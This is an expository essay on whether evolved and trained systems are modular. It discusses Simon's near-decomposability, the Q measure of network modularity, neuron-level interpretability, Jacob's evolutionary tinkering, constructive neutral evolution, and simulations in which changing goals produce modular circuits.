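# Whether evolved and trained systems are modular: tinkering, kludges and changing goals

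## What makes a system modular, and why explanation depends on it

A system is modular to the extent that its parts form groups, called modules, whose members interact strongly with each other and only weakly with the rest of the system. The organs of the human body are an example. The heart pumps blood, and the liver processes much of what the blood carries. Neither lasts long without the other, but a physiologist can explain the heartbeat while saying almost nothing about liver chemistry. Transplant surgery depends on the same separation, which lets a surgeon replace one organ and leave the other in place.

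By contrast, a computer search using trial and error might produce an electronic circuit in which every component does a little of everything. The circuit may work very well, but no component has a job you could state in a sentence, and removing any one of them disturbs every output. An engineer who wants to know how the circuit works therefore has no obvious place to start.

Biological evolution and the training of artificial neural networks both produce working systems that nobody designed. Human designers keep parts separate largely because they have to understand, test and repair what they make. That reason doesn't apply to evolution or training. The biologist François Jacob compared evolution to a tinkerer who works with whatever is at hand. Tinkering often produces a kludge, a solution that works but whose form depends more on its history than on its task. Whether undesigned systems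 are nonetheless modular matters to anyone who hopes for a component-wise explanation of them, which describes what each part does and how the parts combine.

### Near-decomposability

The American economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic treatment in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if he stops to answer the telephone before the last part is in, the whole assembly falls to pieces. Hora first makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When interrupted, Hora has to reassemble a few parts at most.

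If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, Tempus completes the 1,000 uninterrupted additions a watch needs in about 43 attempts per million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten parts per watch, but nine attempts in ten succeed. Simon concluded that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long. His estimate is rough because it counts only about five additions for each of Hora's attempts, the number lost in an interruption, when most attempts run to the full ten. The exact expected number of additions needed to get n in a row without interruption is (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01. This gives about 2.3 million additions per watch for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of just under 2,000.

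Simon did not want anyone to take the number seriously in biology. He concluded that the time a complex form needs to evolve depends on how many stable intermediate forms lie on the way, so that among possible complex forms "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve". The argument assumes that stable intermediates exist. We can also infer little from it about whether the parts are independent, because Hora's subassemblies hold together on the workbench but could still be tightly coupled once they are inside the watch.

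Simon described independence with a second idea, near-decomposability. An example is a building whose outer walls are perfect insulators. Good but imperfect insulating walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach the same temperature after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature. In a table of the rates of heat flow between all pairs of cubicles, sorted by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and the numbers outside the blocks are small or zero.

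In systems with a table of this kind, each subsystem behaves over short periods almost as if the others did not exist. Over long periods it depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so once the temperature in a room has settled, one thermometer reading describes the room as well as a reading from every cubicle would. Simon pointed out that very few conceivable systems are like this, though he thought such systems were common in nature.

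Modularity reduces the number of interactions that someone explaining a system has to examine. If a system has a hundred parts and any two may interact, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to examine. If the parts form ten modules of ten, each module has 45 internal pairs, which makes 450, and the ten modules treated as units have another 45 pairs among them, for a total of 495. The reduction is greater for interactions among three parts at a time, from 161,700 possible triples to 1,320. This reduction depends on being able to treat the modules as units. If one part of the first module acts on one part of the fourth in a way that no aggregate description of the modules captures, the explainer has to go back to the full list of possible interactions.

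Simon also suggested that people may fail to notice or understand complex systems that are not hierarchic, because following them would exceed human memory and powers of calculation. He left open how far the world is hierarchic and how far it only looks that way because people overlook the rest. Anyone looking for modules in an unfamiliar system faces the same uncertainty.

### The vocabulary of evolution and training

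Much of the evidence on where modularity comes from is from computer simulations, which use two kinds of search. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs. It scores each one on a task, discards the worse ones, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. A design's internal arrangement affects its survival only through its effect on the score. The task may be a fixed goal, or the experimenter may change it along the way. Under modularly varying goals, successive tasks combine the same subtasks in different ways.

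The designs are often neural networks, which are sets of simple units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum to get its activation. The weights determine what the network computes, so building a network that can do a task means finding good weights.

Most modern networks get their weights by gradient descent. For each weight w, the procedure calculates how the network's error E would change if that weight moved slightly. It then shifts all the weights at once by a small step in the direction that lowers the error, replacing each w with w − η·∂E/∂w, where η sets the step size. Gradient descent thus calculates which small changes will help before making them, whereas an evolutionary algorithm makes mutations without regard to whether they will help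 and then has to test them.

Regularisation adds a term to the quantity that training reduces. Instead of the error E alone, training might minimise E + λΣw², which penalises large weights, and λ sets how severe the penalty is. A connection cost is a similar penalty on the number, length or strength of connections.

Ablation is a way of studying a finished system. The experimenter switches off a part and records which behaviours change, much as a neurologist infers the role of a brain area from the effects of an injury. The results can mislead if two parts can stand in for each other, because switching off only one may change nothing and wrongly suggest that neither matters.

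### Measuring structural modularity

Researchers use "modularity" to mean two things. Structural modularity is the degree to which a system's connections fall into modules. Functional modularity is the degree to which separate parts carry out separate tasks, which researchers can test by removing or isolating the parts. They can measure structural modularity from a wiring diagram, but to measure functional modularity they have to observe the system at work.

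The usual measure of structural modularity is Q. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced it in 2004 because the programs that divide networks into groups always return some division, even for a network with no meaningful groups at all. In the form that Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, gave it soon afterwards,

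Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ],

where the sum runs over the modules of a proposed division. L is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number of links with both ends inside the module, and d is the sum, over the module's nodes, of the number of links each node has. The first term is the share of links that fall inside the module. The second is the share to expect by chance. Every link has two ends, so the network has 2L ends, of which the module owns d; if the ends paired up at random, both ends of a link would land in the module with probability of about (d/2L)².

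Suppose a network has six nodes that form two triangles, with one extra link between the triangles. L is 7. Each triangle has 3 internal links, and its nodes have 2, 2 and 3 links, so d is also 7. Each module contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, so Q is about 0.36. Other divisions have a lower Q. Putting all six nodes into one module gives exactly 0, because all the links would also be inside that module by chance. Moving one of the two bridging nodes to the other triangle gives 0.12. The Q of a network means the Q of its best division, but finding that division is computationally hard in large networks, so programs usually look for a good one instead.

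Newman and Girvan found Q values between about 0.3 and 0.7 in networks with clear groups. One of their examples was the friendship network of a karate club that later split after a quarrel. Dividing the network in two gave a Q of around 0.4 and matched the actual split almost member for member. But Guimerà and colleagues showed that random networks can also have Q values in this range, so such a value is not enough to show that a network has modules. In a random network of 200 nodes, where each pair has a 2 per cent chance of a link, there is typically a division into seven modules with about 36 internal links each, compared with about 8 each in a division made at random. This gives a Q of nearly 0.5. There are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some will have a high Q by chance. The problem is worst in sparse networks. *The modularity of random graphs on the hyperbolic plane* (2021) reports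 that Lichev and Mitsche proved that large random networks with exactly three links per node almost always have a Q above two thirds.

Normalised Q corrects for this:

normalised Q = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand).

Q_rand is the average Q of randomised networks of the same size and with the same number of links at each node, and Q_max is the highest Q that any comparable network reaches. A typical random network then has a normalised Q of about 0, and the most modular one has a normalised Q of 1. For the two triangles, there are 54 ways to wire the six labelled nodes so that each keeps its number of links and no link is doubled. The best divisions of these 54 networks have an average Q of about 0.18, and none exceeds 0.36. The two triangles' Q of 0.36 is therefore a normalised Q of 1, while a Q of 0.5 in a larger and sparser network may be a normalised Q of about 0.

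### Structure without function, and function without structure

Even a well-calibrated Q measures only wiring. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested how much can be inferred from it about function by building networks whose structural modularity they could set. Each network had two densely connected halves of 100 neurons, and each half received its own picture of a handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. One tidy solution is for each half to recognise its own digit and send the other half a single bit, odd or even. They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that were present, which gives Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), with a maximum of 0.5.

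After training the networks by gradient descent, they used three measures to check whether each half had specialised in its own digit. At a Q of 0.35 there was little or no specialisation. One measure began to rise at around 0.4, and the other two only above 0.49, where there are about a hundred connections in each direction out of a possible 10,000. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), a later study with halves of 25 neurons, included an ablation test among its measures and again found only weak specialisation in networks with Q above 0.4. Specialisation became stronger when neurons or connections were scarce, and weaker when the two digits tended to coincide. These are toy networks on a toy task, but the halves mostly failed to divide the work cleanly even though the task was about as favourable to such a division as one could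 make it.

The fruit fly embryo provides the reverse case. Four of its gap genes (*hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*) regulate one another and help to lay out the future segments of the body. Their network is so small and densely connected that no clusters stand out in its wiring. Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, deleted the genes one at a time from a computer model fitted to measurements of the real embryo. In each of three regions along the trunk, one gene was dispensable: *knirps* towards the front, *giant* in the middle and *hunchback* further back. The remaining three genes in each region form a subcircuit with the same pattern of regulation but different strengths, and the subcircuits behave differently. Towards the front they hold the boundaries of gene activity in place, while further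 back the boundaries drift forward over time.

So the network has functional modules but no structural ones, although calling these subcircuits modules stretches the ordinary sense of the word. Any two of them share two of their three genes, and *Krüppel* belongs to all three subcircuits. A biologist can explain the front of the trunk without mentioning *knirps*, which makes the explanation simpler, but cannot divide the network into separate pieces and study each on its own. Verd and colleagues also describe an earlier computational search for small gene networks that could perform two different functions. Some of the networks it found had a separate circuit for each function, some used exactly the same genes and links for both, and most fell between these extremes.

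The digit experiment also illustrates a more general objection to Q. Q counts connections, and the number of connections between two groups of parts is a poor guide to how much information passes between them. The digit task required one bit to pass between the groups, and a hundred connections were enough to blur the division of labour. Two strong connections can also carry the same signal with opposite signs and cancel, so two groups can have many connections between them and exchange no information. In a neural network, weights are not simply present or absent, so a researcher must first decide how to turn them into links, for example by their size or by how often two neurons are active together. Different choices can give different values of Q for the same network.

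Measuring the information directly can also mislead. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much you can learn about one quantity from another, will be high between two parts that never communicate if both receive the same input. Ablation and similar interventions avoid this error because they test whether one part depends on another, but they take far more work than counting links.

### The choice of units

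Both kinds of modularity also depend on what we take the parts to be. For example, a system might have two quantities, x and y, where each step triples x and leaves y unchanged. Neither affects the other, so the system is perfectly modular under this description. But the same system can also be described by the sum s = x + y and the difference t = x − y. Each step then turns s into 2s + t and t into s + 2t. These quantities depend on each other, so the system is not modular when s and t are taken as its parts.

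Choosing units is seldom a problem for a body, since organs and cells have visible edges. A neural network has at least three candidates. The first is the neuron, which has some claim to be the natural unit because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. The second is a direction in activation space. The activations of n neurons form a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a particular mixture of activations. A concept might correspond to such a mixture rather than to any single neuron. The third is a group of weights. For one of the measures in the digit experiment, Béna and Goodman searched for the 5 per cent of a trained network's weights that did best at recognising one of the digits, then looked at which half of the network those weights were in.

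The main argument against treating neurons as a network's parts is superposition, the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog in a picture. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but many more can be nearly so. Even two neurons can represent three features, using the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. Each feature interferes somewhat with the other two, but this seldom does harm if the three rarely occur together. However, the first neuron responds to all three features, so its activation alone does not reveal which is present. If large networks work like this, a map of connections between neurons could look tangled even if a map of connections between features was orderly.

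That reasoning led much of the field to use features as its units. Anthropic (2025), for instance, described a method that first identifies features, the interpretable building blocks of a model's computation, and then traces the circuits through which they interact. A common tool for identifying features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list.

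Two papers in 2026 returned to the neuron as a unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that certain neurons in language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to a model's output, whereas most earlier work had studied what activates them. One neuron makes the same contribution in two unrelated contexts, promoting the name John both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in roughly 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer.

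In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known tangled neurons, those in the image-recognition network InceptionV1. Cammarata attributed the tangle to faults in the network's architecture and to weak tools, and reported that correcting the architecture made nearly all the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. The argument is strongest for that network. For language models, Cammarata gave a preliminary estimate that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, but conceded that the figure depends on what counts as a single job.

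A component can have a clear job and still interact with thousands of others, so legible neurons would not by themselves make a network modular. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open language models must keep active for each token (a word or piece of a word) if their predictions are to stay almost as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. That makes about four hundred times as many pairs of neurons to consider, unless the neurons fall into groups that one can treat as units.

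## Jacob's argument that evolution works like a tinkerer

In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the text of a lecture at Berkeley, François Jacob (1977) argued that natural selection is better compared to a tinkerer than to an engineer, the comparison biologists had often made. Jacob was a cell geneticist at the Institut Pasteur in Paris who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1965 for work on how cells control their genes. In his account, an engineer plans the product in advance and uses materials prepared for the job and machines that serve only that job. A good engineer's product also comes close to the best that the technology of the day allows. A tinkerer has no definite product in mind, makes do with materials such as string and old cardboard, and ends up with something that works well enough.

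Jacob took the idea of the tinkerer from the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, whose *La Pensée sauvage* (1962) compares mythical thought to *bricolage*, odd-job work done with whatever is at hand. Jacob was mainly interested in the materials. An engineer's parts have a definite function before the work begins, whereas a tinkerer keeps things because they might be useful, and each could serve several purposes. A tinkerer can turn an old bicycle wheel into a roulette wheel. Evolution likewise made wings from legs and part of the ear from a piece of jaw.

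Many biologists at first thought Jacob's argument was too obvious to need saying, according to the Embryo Project's article *"Evolution and Tinkering" (1977), by Francois Jacob*. They began to cite the essay more after 1983, when Walter Gehring's group in Basel discovered the homeobox, a stretch of DNA in genes that control the layout of the body. Researchers soon found it in animals from flies to humans, so very different bodies were using versions of the same control genes.

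### Lungs, eyes, blood and brains

Jacob follows the biologist Ernst Mayr in tracing the lung to freshwater fish that lived in stagnant pools with too little oxygen. The fish began swallowing air and absorbed some of the oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger surface absorbed more, so selection favoured fish whose oesophagus had pouches. Each stage gave a fish a slightly more useful oesophagus than its rivals had, and over many generations the pouches grew into lungs.

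Two tinkerers with the same problem will probably solve it differently. Eyes, for example, have evolved many times, using at least three optical principles. Octopuses and vertebrates both evolved lens eyes that work in almost the same way, but the light-sensitive cells point towards the light in octopuses and away from it in vertebrates.

At the molecular level, evolution tinkers mainly with duplicated genes. When a cell has only one copy of a gene, most changes to it do harm, and selection removes them. With two copies, one can keep doing the old job while the other accumulates mutations, a few of which may give it a new job. Jacob overstated the case when he put the chance of a working protein appearing from a random sequence at practically zero, since biologists have found genes that arose from noncoding DNA. But duplication remains a major source of new genes.

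The example most relevant to modularity is a set of three reaction chains in the blood, which are responsible for clotting, inflammation, and the complement system, which helps the body destroy microbes. Each chain has about ten proteins, all initially inactive. Once activated, the first protein cuts the second at a specific point, a product of that reaction cuts the third, and so on. The chains are not fully independent, because a fragment from one can act in another or in a quite different process.

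Jacob's last example is the human brain. Following the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, he describes an old structure that governs emotions and bodily functions, and a newer one on top of it, the neocortex, that handles reasoning. He says evolution never fully coordinated the two, and compares the result to a jet engine on an old horse cart. Neuroscientists have since rejected this layered picture. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, 2020) explains that all vertebrates have the same main brain regions, and that evolution modified those regions instead of stacking new ones on old.

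The correction arguably makes the brain a better example of tinkering, since a tinkerer alters old parts. It also removes a poor guide to entanglement. A horse cart with a jet engine would work badly, but a mechanic could explain the engine without mentioning the cart.

### Imperfect, contingent and entangled

The standard biological example of a kludge is the giraffe's recurrent laryngeal nerve. In *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021) count it among the unnecessarily complex features of living things. The nerve connects the brain to the nearby larynx, but it runs down the whole neck into the chest, loops round an artery near the heart and comes back up. In the giraffe's fish ancestors, the corresponding nerve took a fairly direct route past the same artery to the gills. As necks lengthened, the artery stayed near the heart and the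 nerve stretched, because no small mutation could move the nerve to the other side of the artery.

People who call something a kludge, or a product of tinkering, may mean any of three things, and only the third conflicts with modularity. They may mean that it is imperfect, so a better design for the same task exists. They may mean that it is historically contingent, so it depends on accidents of the past and would come out differently if, in the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's image, one replayed the tape of life. Or they may mean that it is entangled, with parts that depend on one another so heavily that nobody can explain one without the others.

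Several of Jacob's examples show imperfections that don't make an organism's parts harder to separate. The lecture quotes Darwin on the honeybee, whose sting causes its own death, and cites an estimate that half of all human conceptions end in spontaneous abortion, often because the embryo has the wrong number of chromosomes.

Kamoun (2017) illustrates contingency with the QWERTY keyboard, which survives on smartphones although nothing about a smartphone requires it. Aliens who studied only present-day people would struggle to discover the reason for the layout, but they could easily discover what each key does. Similarly, history explains why the octopus retina faces one way and ours the other, but both eyes have a lens that focuses light and a retina that detects it, so someone who understands one eye can explain most of the other.

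A system can also be entangled when it is nearly optimal. A good compression program makes a computer file almost as short as possible, but in many formats a single wrong digit then garbles everything after it, and you can't read a passage from the middle without decoding what comes before.

The giraffe's nerve is imperfect and contingent but hardly entangled, because it only carries signals to and from the larynx. Its detour does create one link, between the aorta and the voice, that is unexpected given the nerve's function. The nerve takes the same route in humans, so a swelling of the aorta in the chest can press on it and make a person hoarse. An explanation of hoarseness has to consider that link, though an explanation of a healthy voice can ignore it.

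### Does tinkering produce a tangle?

Jacob holds that a system's properties "can be explained by the properties of its components", although nobody could have deduced them from the components in advance. He never claims that the products of tinkering are an exception. He is more pessimistic about the molecules that carry signals in the body, but this pessimism is also about prediction, since biologists can't guess what such molecules will be like and have to isolate and analyse them.

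Readers could still easily take the lecture as a reason to expect evolved systems not to be modular. On this reading, evolution reuses existing parts without a plan, reuse leaves parts with several functions, and a system made of such parts can't be explained one part at a time.

Few dispute that evolution reuses parts, but it is less clear whether reuse leaves them with several functions. Sometimes a part exchanges one function for another, as when a leg becomes a wing. Gene duplication can turn one part into two, each with its own function. In the blood, protein fragments took on new uses while the original chains kept working. Reuse therefore entangles a system only when a part gains a new function and keeps the old one.

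Even then, explanation may become harder but still be possible, as with the overlapping subcircuits that Verd and colleagues found in the fly embryo. A fragment that links clotting to inflammation adds one more connection to explain. A few such connections would be manageable, but thousands might not be, and the lecture gives no estimate of how many there are.

The lecture also contains the start of an argument for modularity. "To create is to recombine," Jacob writes, and parts can be recombined successfully only if they still work when moved. By his count, all vertebrates are made of at most 200 types of cell and differ mainly in the number and arrangement of those cells. He also thought that mammals diverged mostly through changes in when and where genes are active, and much less through changes in the proteins themselves.

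Laboratory work also supports this view. *Evolution of Modularity*, an online summary of a chapter by the systems biologist Uri Alon, notes that pieces of proteins keep their function when researchers fuse them to other proteins, and that a bacterium given a different receptor circuit will follow a different chemical. It lists the ribosome, the large molecular machine that assembles proteins, as an exception. The evolutionary evidence is also biased, because combinations that failed left no descendants, so the parts we find in many places are the ones that could be moved.

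### How history can entangle parts

The philosopher William Wimsatt used the term generative entrenchment for one way that old parts become hard to change. The more other features depend on a feature, the more entrenched it is. What forms early in an embryo usually sets the conditions for what forms later, so a mutation in an early step tends to disrupt many later ones, and selection removes it. Late steps are freer to vary. The longer a feature lasts, the more new features can evolve that rely on it, which entrenches it further. This account fits Jacob's observation that mammal embryos are very similar at first and diverge only gradually.

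The notochord, a stiff rod along the back of the embryo, is an example. In the lancelet, a small fish-like animal, it supports the adult's body. In humans little of it remains after birth, but the embryo still needs it because its chemical signals help organise the developing spinal cord.

An entrenched part is indispensable, but it can still be easy to understand. Almost everything in a modern house depends on the electricity supply, for example, and the supply is easy to explain. But entrenched parts are hard to study by ablation, because switching one off breaks everything that depends on it, and the experimenter learns little about what the part itself does.

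In constructive neutral evolution, parts that once worked separately come to depend on each other, and a system can gain parts and dependencies that do nothing to improve it. The biologist Arlin Stoltzfus set out the theory in 1999, and *Irremediable complexity?* (Gray, Lukeš and colleagues, 2010) later brought it to a wider audience.

Suppose that a molecule A does a useful job unaided and happens to stick to a molecule B, which has a job of its own. The contact has no use at first, but it helps hold A in shape. A mutation that would have made A lose its shape is now harmless as long as B is present. Selection no longer removes the mutation, and it may spread through the population by chance (genetic drift). Once it has spread, the cell does the same things as before, but A cannot work without B, and selection removes any later mutation that would separate them.

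Lukeš, Archibald and colleagues (2011) argue in *How a Neutral Evolutionary Ratchet Can Build Cellular Complexity* that the process runs backwards less often than forwards, because A can come to depend on B in many ways and regains its independence only if mutation undoes all of them.

As a rough calculation, suppose A works alone only if ten positions in its genetic sequence all hold their original letter, of four possible, but works with any letters there while B is present. If mutation is equally likely to change any letter into any other, each position will hold its original letter a quarter of the time in the long run. The probability that all ten do is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If only one position mattered, A would be independent a quarter of the time, too often for the process to count as a ratchet.

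The mould *Neurospora* is a simple case. Some of its mitochondrial genes contain introns, stretches that the cell has to remove from the RNA copy of the gene. Some introns of this type can cut themselves out, but those in *Neurospora* need a protein whose main job is to attach an amino acid to the molecule that carries it to the ribosome. Lukeš and colleagues think the protein first bound to the introns by accident, and the introns could then lose the ability to cut themselves out. Other researchers have proposed that the introns decayed first and the protein then compensated. Lukeš and colleagues object that moulds with decayed introns would have been at a serious disadvantage in the meantime. On either account, the protein is now part of two processes, and removing it would disrupt both.

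The parasite that causes African sleeping sickness, *Trypanosoma brucei*, is a more extreme case. Twelve of the RNA messages in its mitochondria need correction before the cell can use them to make ordinary mitochondrial proteins. To correct them, the cell inserts a single chemical letter 2,965 times and deletes it 318 times, using more than 1,000 small guide RNAs and over 70 proteins. Gray and colleagues suggested that large biological machines may often be the result of "runaway bureaucracy", in a passage that Brunet and Doolittle quote at the start of their paper on the theory.

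The Evolution and Medicine Review objected that useless machinery puts an organism at a disadvantage, so selection should eventually remove it. Whether selection does so depends on the size of the population. Drift outweighs selection roughly when a mutation's disadvantage is smaller than one divided by the effective population size, which is usually well below the number of individuals alive. Chance would therefore mostly decide the fate of a mutation that reduces the number of offspring by one in 100,000 in a population of 10,000, but selection would remove it from a population of 100 million bacteria. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues point out that bacteria, which often have very large populations, do tend to have leaner molecular machines. They also concede that the theory has no mathematical form yet and that most of its proposed examples are speculative.

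Researchers have tested the theory in a few cases by reconstructing ancestral molecules. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues describe an experiment by Finnigan and colleagues on a proton pump in yeast. The pump contains a ring of ten subunits. Most organisms with cell nuclei have two kinds of subunit in the ring, but fungi have three. The third kind arose when a gene duplicated and the two copies lost different binding surfaces, so the ring came to need both. When Finnigan and colleagues put an ancestral version into modern yeast and compared the two, they found no sign that the third kind of subunit had added a function.

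Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has a different history. Its subunits may have begun to pair up for no benefit, but when the pairs joined into groups of four, the protein at once gained useful properties, such as binding oxygen more readily once it has bound some. In *A ratchet for protein complexity*, Doolittle (2012) grants that nobody can ever rule out some subtle advantage for the yeast ring, but considers neutrality the most justifiable default. *An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes* suggests that in a significant fraction of complexes made of identical subunits, joining together probably contributes nothing to the protein's biochemical function.

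The yeast ring is only a small problem for explaining a system component by component. It has one more kind of part than it needs, but it is still a ring in a pump, and a biologist who treats the pump as a unit can ignore the change. The *Neurospora* protein is a more serious problem because it links two processes that had worked separately.

Neutral change can also separate functions. If a gene active in both the liver and the brain is duplicated, one copy may lose its activity in the liver and the other its activity in the brain. The animal then needs both copies, as the theory predicts, but each has a narrower role than the original gene.

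### Engineers also tinker

Calcott, Levy and colleagues (2015) object in *Engineering and Biology* that Jacob compared evolution with an idealised engineer. Real engineers rely heavily on trial and error, and their foresight is often poor. Thomas Edison, for example, at first expected people to use the phonograph mainly for business communication.

Software is the main example. In the 1970s and 1980s, many large projects followed the "waterfall" method, in which programmers settled the requirements, designed the system, wrote it and tested it, in that order. By some estimates, more than half of large software projects failed, and critics often blamed following this method too strictly. Programmers now mostly work in short cycles, change their goals as they go, and usually modify existing code instead of starting from scratch.

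Software can look as if it evolved. The computer scientists Brian Foote and Joseph Yoder called software with no discernible structure a "Big Ball of Mud", and thought most software was like this. They explained that "People build Big Balls of Mud because they work".

This weakens the contrast between engineers and evolution, but makes the link between tinkering and tangled designs more plausible. Programmers know what modularity is and mostly want it, yet they still produce tangled code when they have to patch old programs to meet changing demands. They do have one remedy that evolution lacks. They can refactor, which means reorganising a program without changing what it does, so that later changes are easier.

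Undirected mutation could conceivably have a similar effect. Calcott and colleagues cite Raman and Wagner, who found that many different digital circuits compute the same function and that small changes can turn one into another without loss of function. A population might drift this way from a tangled circuit to a tidy one, but if the two work equally well, nothing would keep it there.

Calcott and colleagues also distinguish how a system was made from what it is like. An engineer can copy the way a gecko's foot sticks to the ceiling without knowing how the foot evolved, an example that Calcott (2014) had used earlier. By the same reasoning, one has to examine a cell's workings to conclude that they are a tangle, because the cell's history alone can't show this.

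Alon (2003), in *Biological Networks*, was surprised by how much circuits that had evolved by random tinkering looked like good engineering. The principles shared by evolved and engineered networks included modularity, tolerance of variation in the components, and the repeated use of a few small circuits. These circuits, called network motifs, are patterns of connection that occur much more often in biological networks than in random ones.

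In one common version of a motif called the feedforward loop, gene X activates gene Y, and gene Z switches on only when the products of both X and Y are present. If a signal activates X briefly, Y's product doesn't have time to build up, so Z stays off. If the signal lasts, Z switches on after a delay. The loop filters out brief signals, a routine task in electronics.

Calcott and colleagues think it is premature to say that motifs evolved because of such abilities, since neutral processes can also produce them. The loop filters signals whatever its origin, so this question matters little for explaining how a living cell works. A more important problem is that a common pattern need not be a module. Each of the three genes may also respond to a dozen others, so the loop may behave quite differently in the cell than it does in isolation. Some evolved circuits can't be broken down into modules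 at all.

Calcott and colleagues observe that modularity would help a tinkerer because it makes a system easier to alter piece by piece. But that alone does not explain why evolved systems would be modular. Unlike a programmer, who may do extra work today to make next year's changes easier, natural selection cannot favour a structure because of changes that have not yet happened.

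## Simulated evolution under changing goals

Natural selection can adapt a population to changes that keep happening, although it cannot prepare one for changes that have not happened yet. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used computer simulations to argue that some kinds of repeated change can produce modules.

Evolutionary algorithms usually produce tangled designs, even for tasks that a person would easily divide into parts. According to Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, researchers who evolve neural networks, hardware or software find the resulting systems hard to understand and can almost never split them into subsystems. Starting from a modular design doesn't help, because the population quickly moves away from it. Yet organisms have organs and limbs, and many proteins consist of distinct pieces. *Evolution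 of Modularity* examines what biological evolution has that the algorithms lack.

### Logic circuits with alternating goals

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits made of NAND gates. A NAND gate has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only when both are 1. Enough of these gates, suitably wired, can compute any logical function. Each circuit received four inputs and had to compute

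(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W),

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The circuit should therefore output 1 only if X differs from Y and Z differs from W. An engineer would build one part to compare X with Y, another to compare Z with W, and a third to combine the results.

In some runs the goal stayed fixed. In others it alternated every 20 generations with a second goal, (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W). These are modularly varying goals, because both use the same two comparisons and differ only in the last step. The goals require different outputs for eight of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that is perfect for one goal is correct for only half the inputs after a switch.

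| | Fixed goal | Alternating goals |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a perfect circuit | 36 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Generations needed | about 9,000 | about 1,400 |
| Normalised Q | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Gates in a typical circuit | 10 | 11 |

The circuits that evolved under the fixed goal were barely more modular than random networks. Those that evolved under alternating goals had the three modules an engineer would choose, one for each XOR and a third that computed AND or OR, depending on the current goal. When the goal switched, the population produced a perfect circuit again in only about five generations.

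One possible wiring of the third module shows how this can happen so quickly. Call the outputs of the two XOR modules A and B. Three gates can compute A OR B if the first gate receives A on both its inputs, the second receives B on both, and the last receives the outputs of the other two. To compute A AND B instead, the circuit needs two mutations, one that moves an input of the first gate from A to B and one that moves an input of the second gate from B to A. When the goal changes from OR to AND, the old circuit is right on eight of the 16 inputs. Moving the first gate's input raises that to 12, and moving the second gate's input raises it to 16. Selection can therefore favour each mutation as it appears, and the XOR modules stay as they are.

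### Why a fixed goal destroys modules

Kashtan and Alon also alternated goals that had no subtasks in common. No modules evolved, so changing the goal is not enough to produce them. In another test, they started with a modular circuit and kept the goal fixed while selecting for small circuits. The circuit lost its modularity within tens of generations.

In later work with Mayo, Kashtan and Alon gave two reasons for losses like this. Non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones, and they usually perform better on the task once solutions are penalized for the parts they use.

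A rough count illustrates the difference in numbers. Suppose a mutation moves one input of a gate in an XOR module to another point in the circuit, chosen at random. An 11-gate circuit has 15 points to choose from, the four circuit inputs and the 11 gate outputs. Excluding the gate's own output and the input's present source leaves 13, of which four are in the same module and nine are outside it. More than two thirds of such mutations would therefore connect the module to another part of the circuit. Most would also break the circuit, but so many of these connections are possible that evolution nearly always produces one that is harmless or even helpful.

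*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, another study by Kashtan and colleagues, shows how a tangled circuit can use fewer parts. Its fixed goal was to report whether x equals y and w equals z. The evolved circuits were tangled and had 11 gates, the fewest that can do the task. A modular design needs 12, five for each comparison and two to combine the results. The tangled circuits save one gate because the two comparisons share some of the work.

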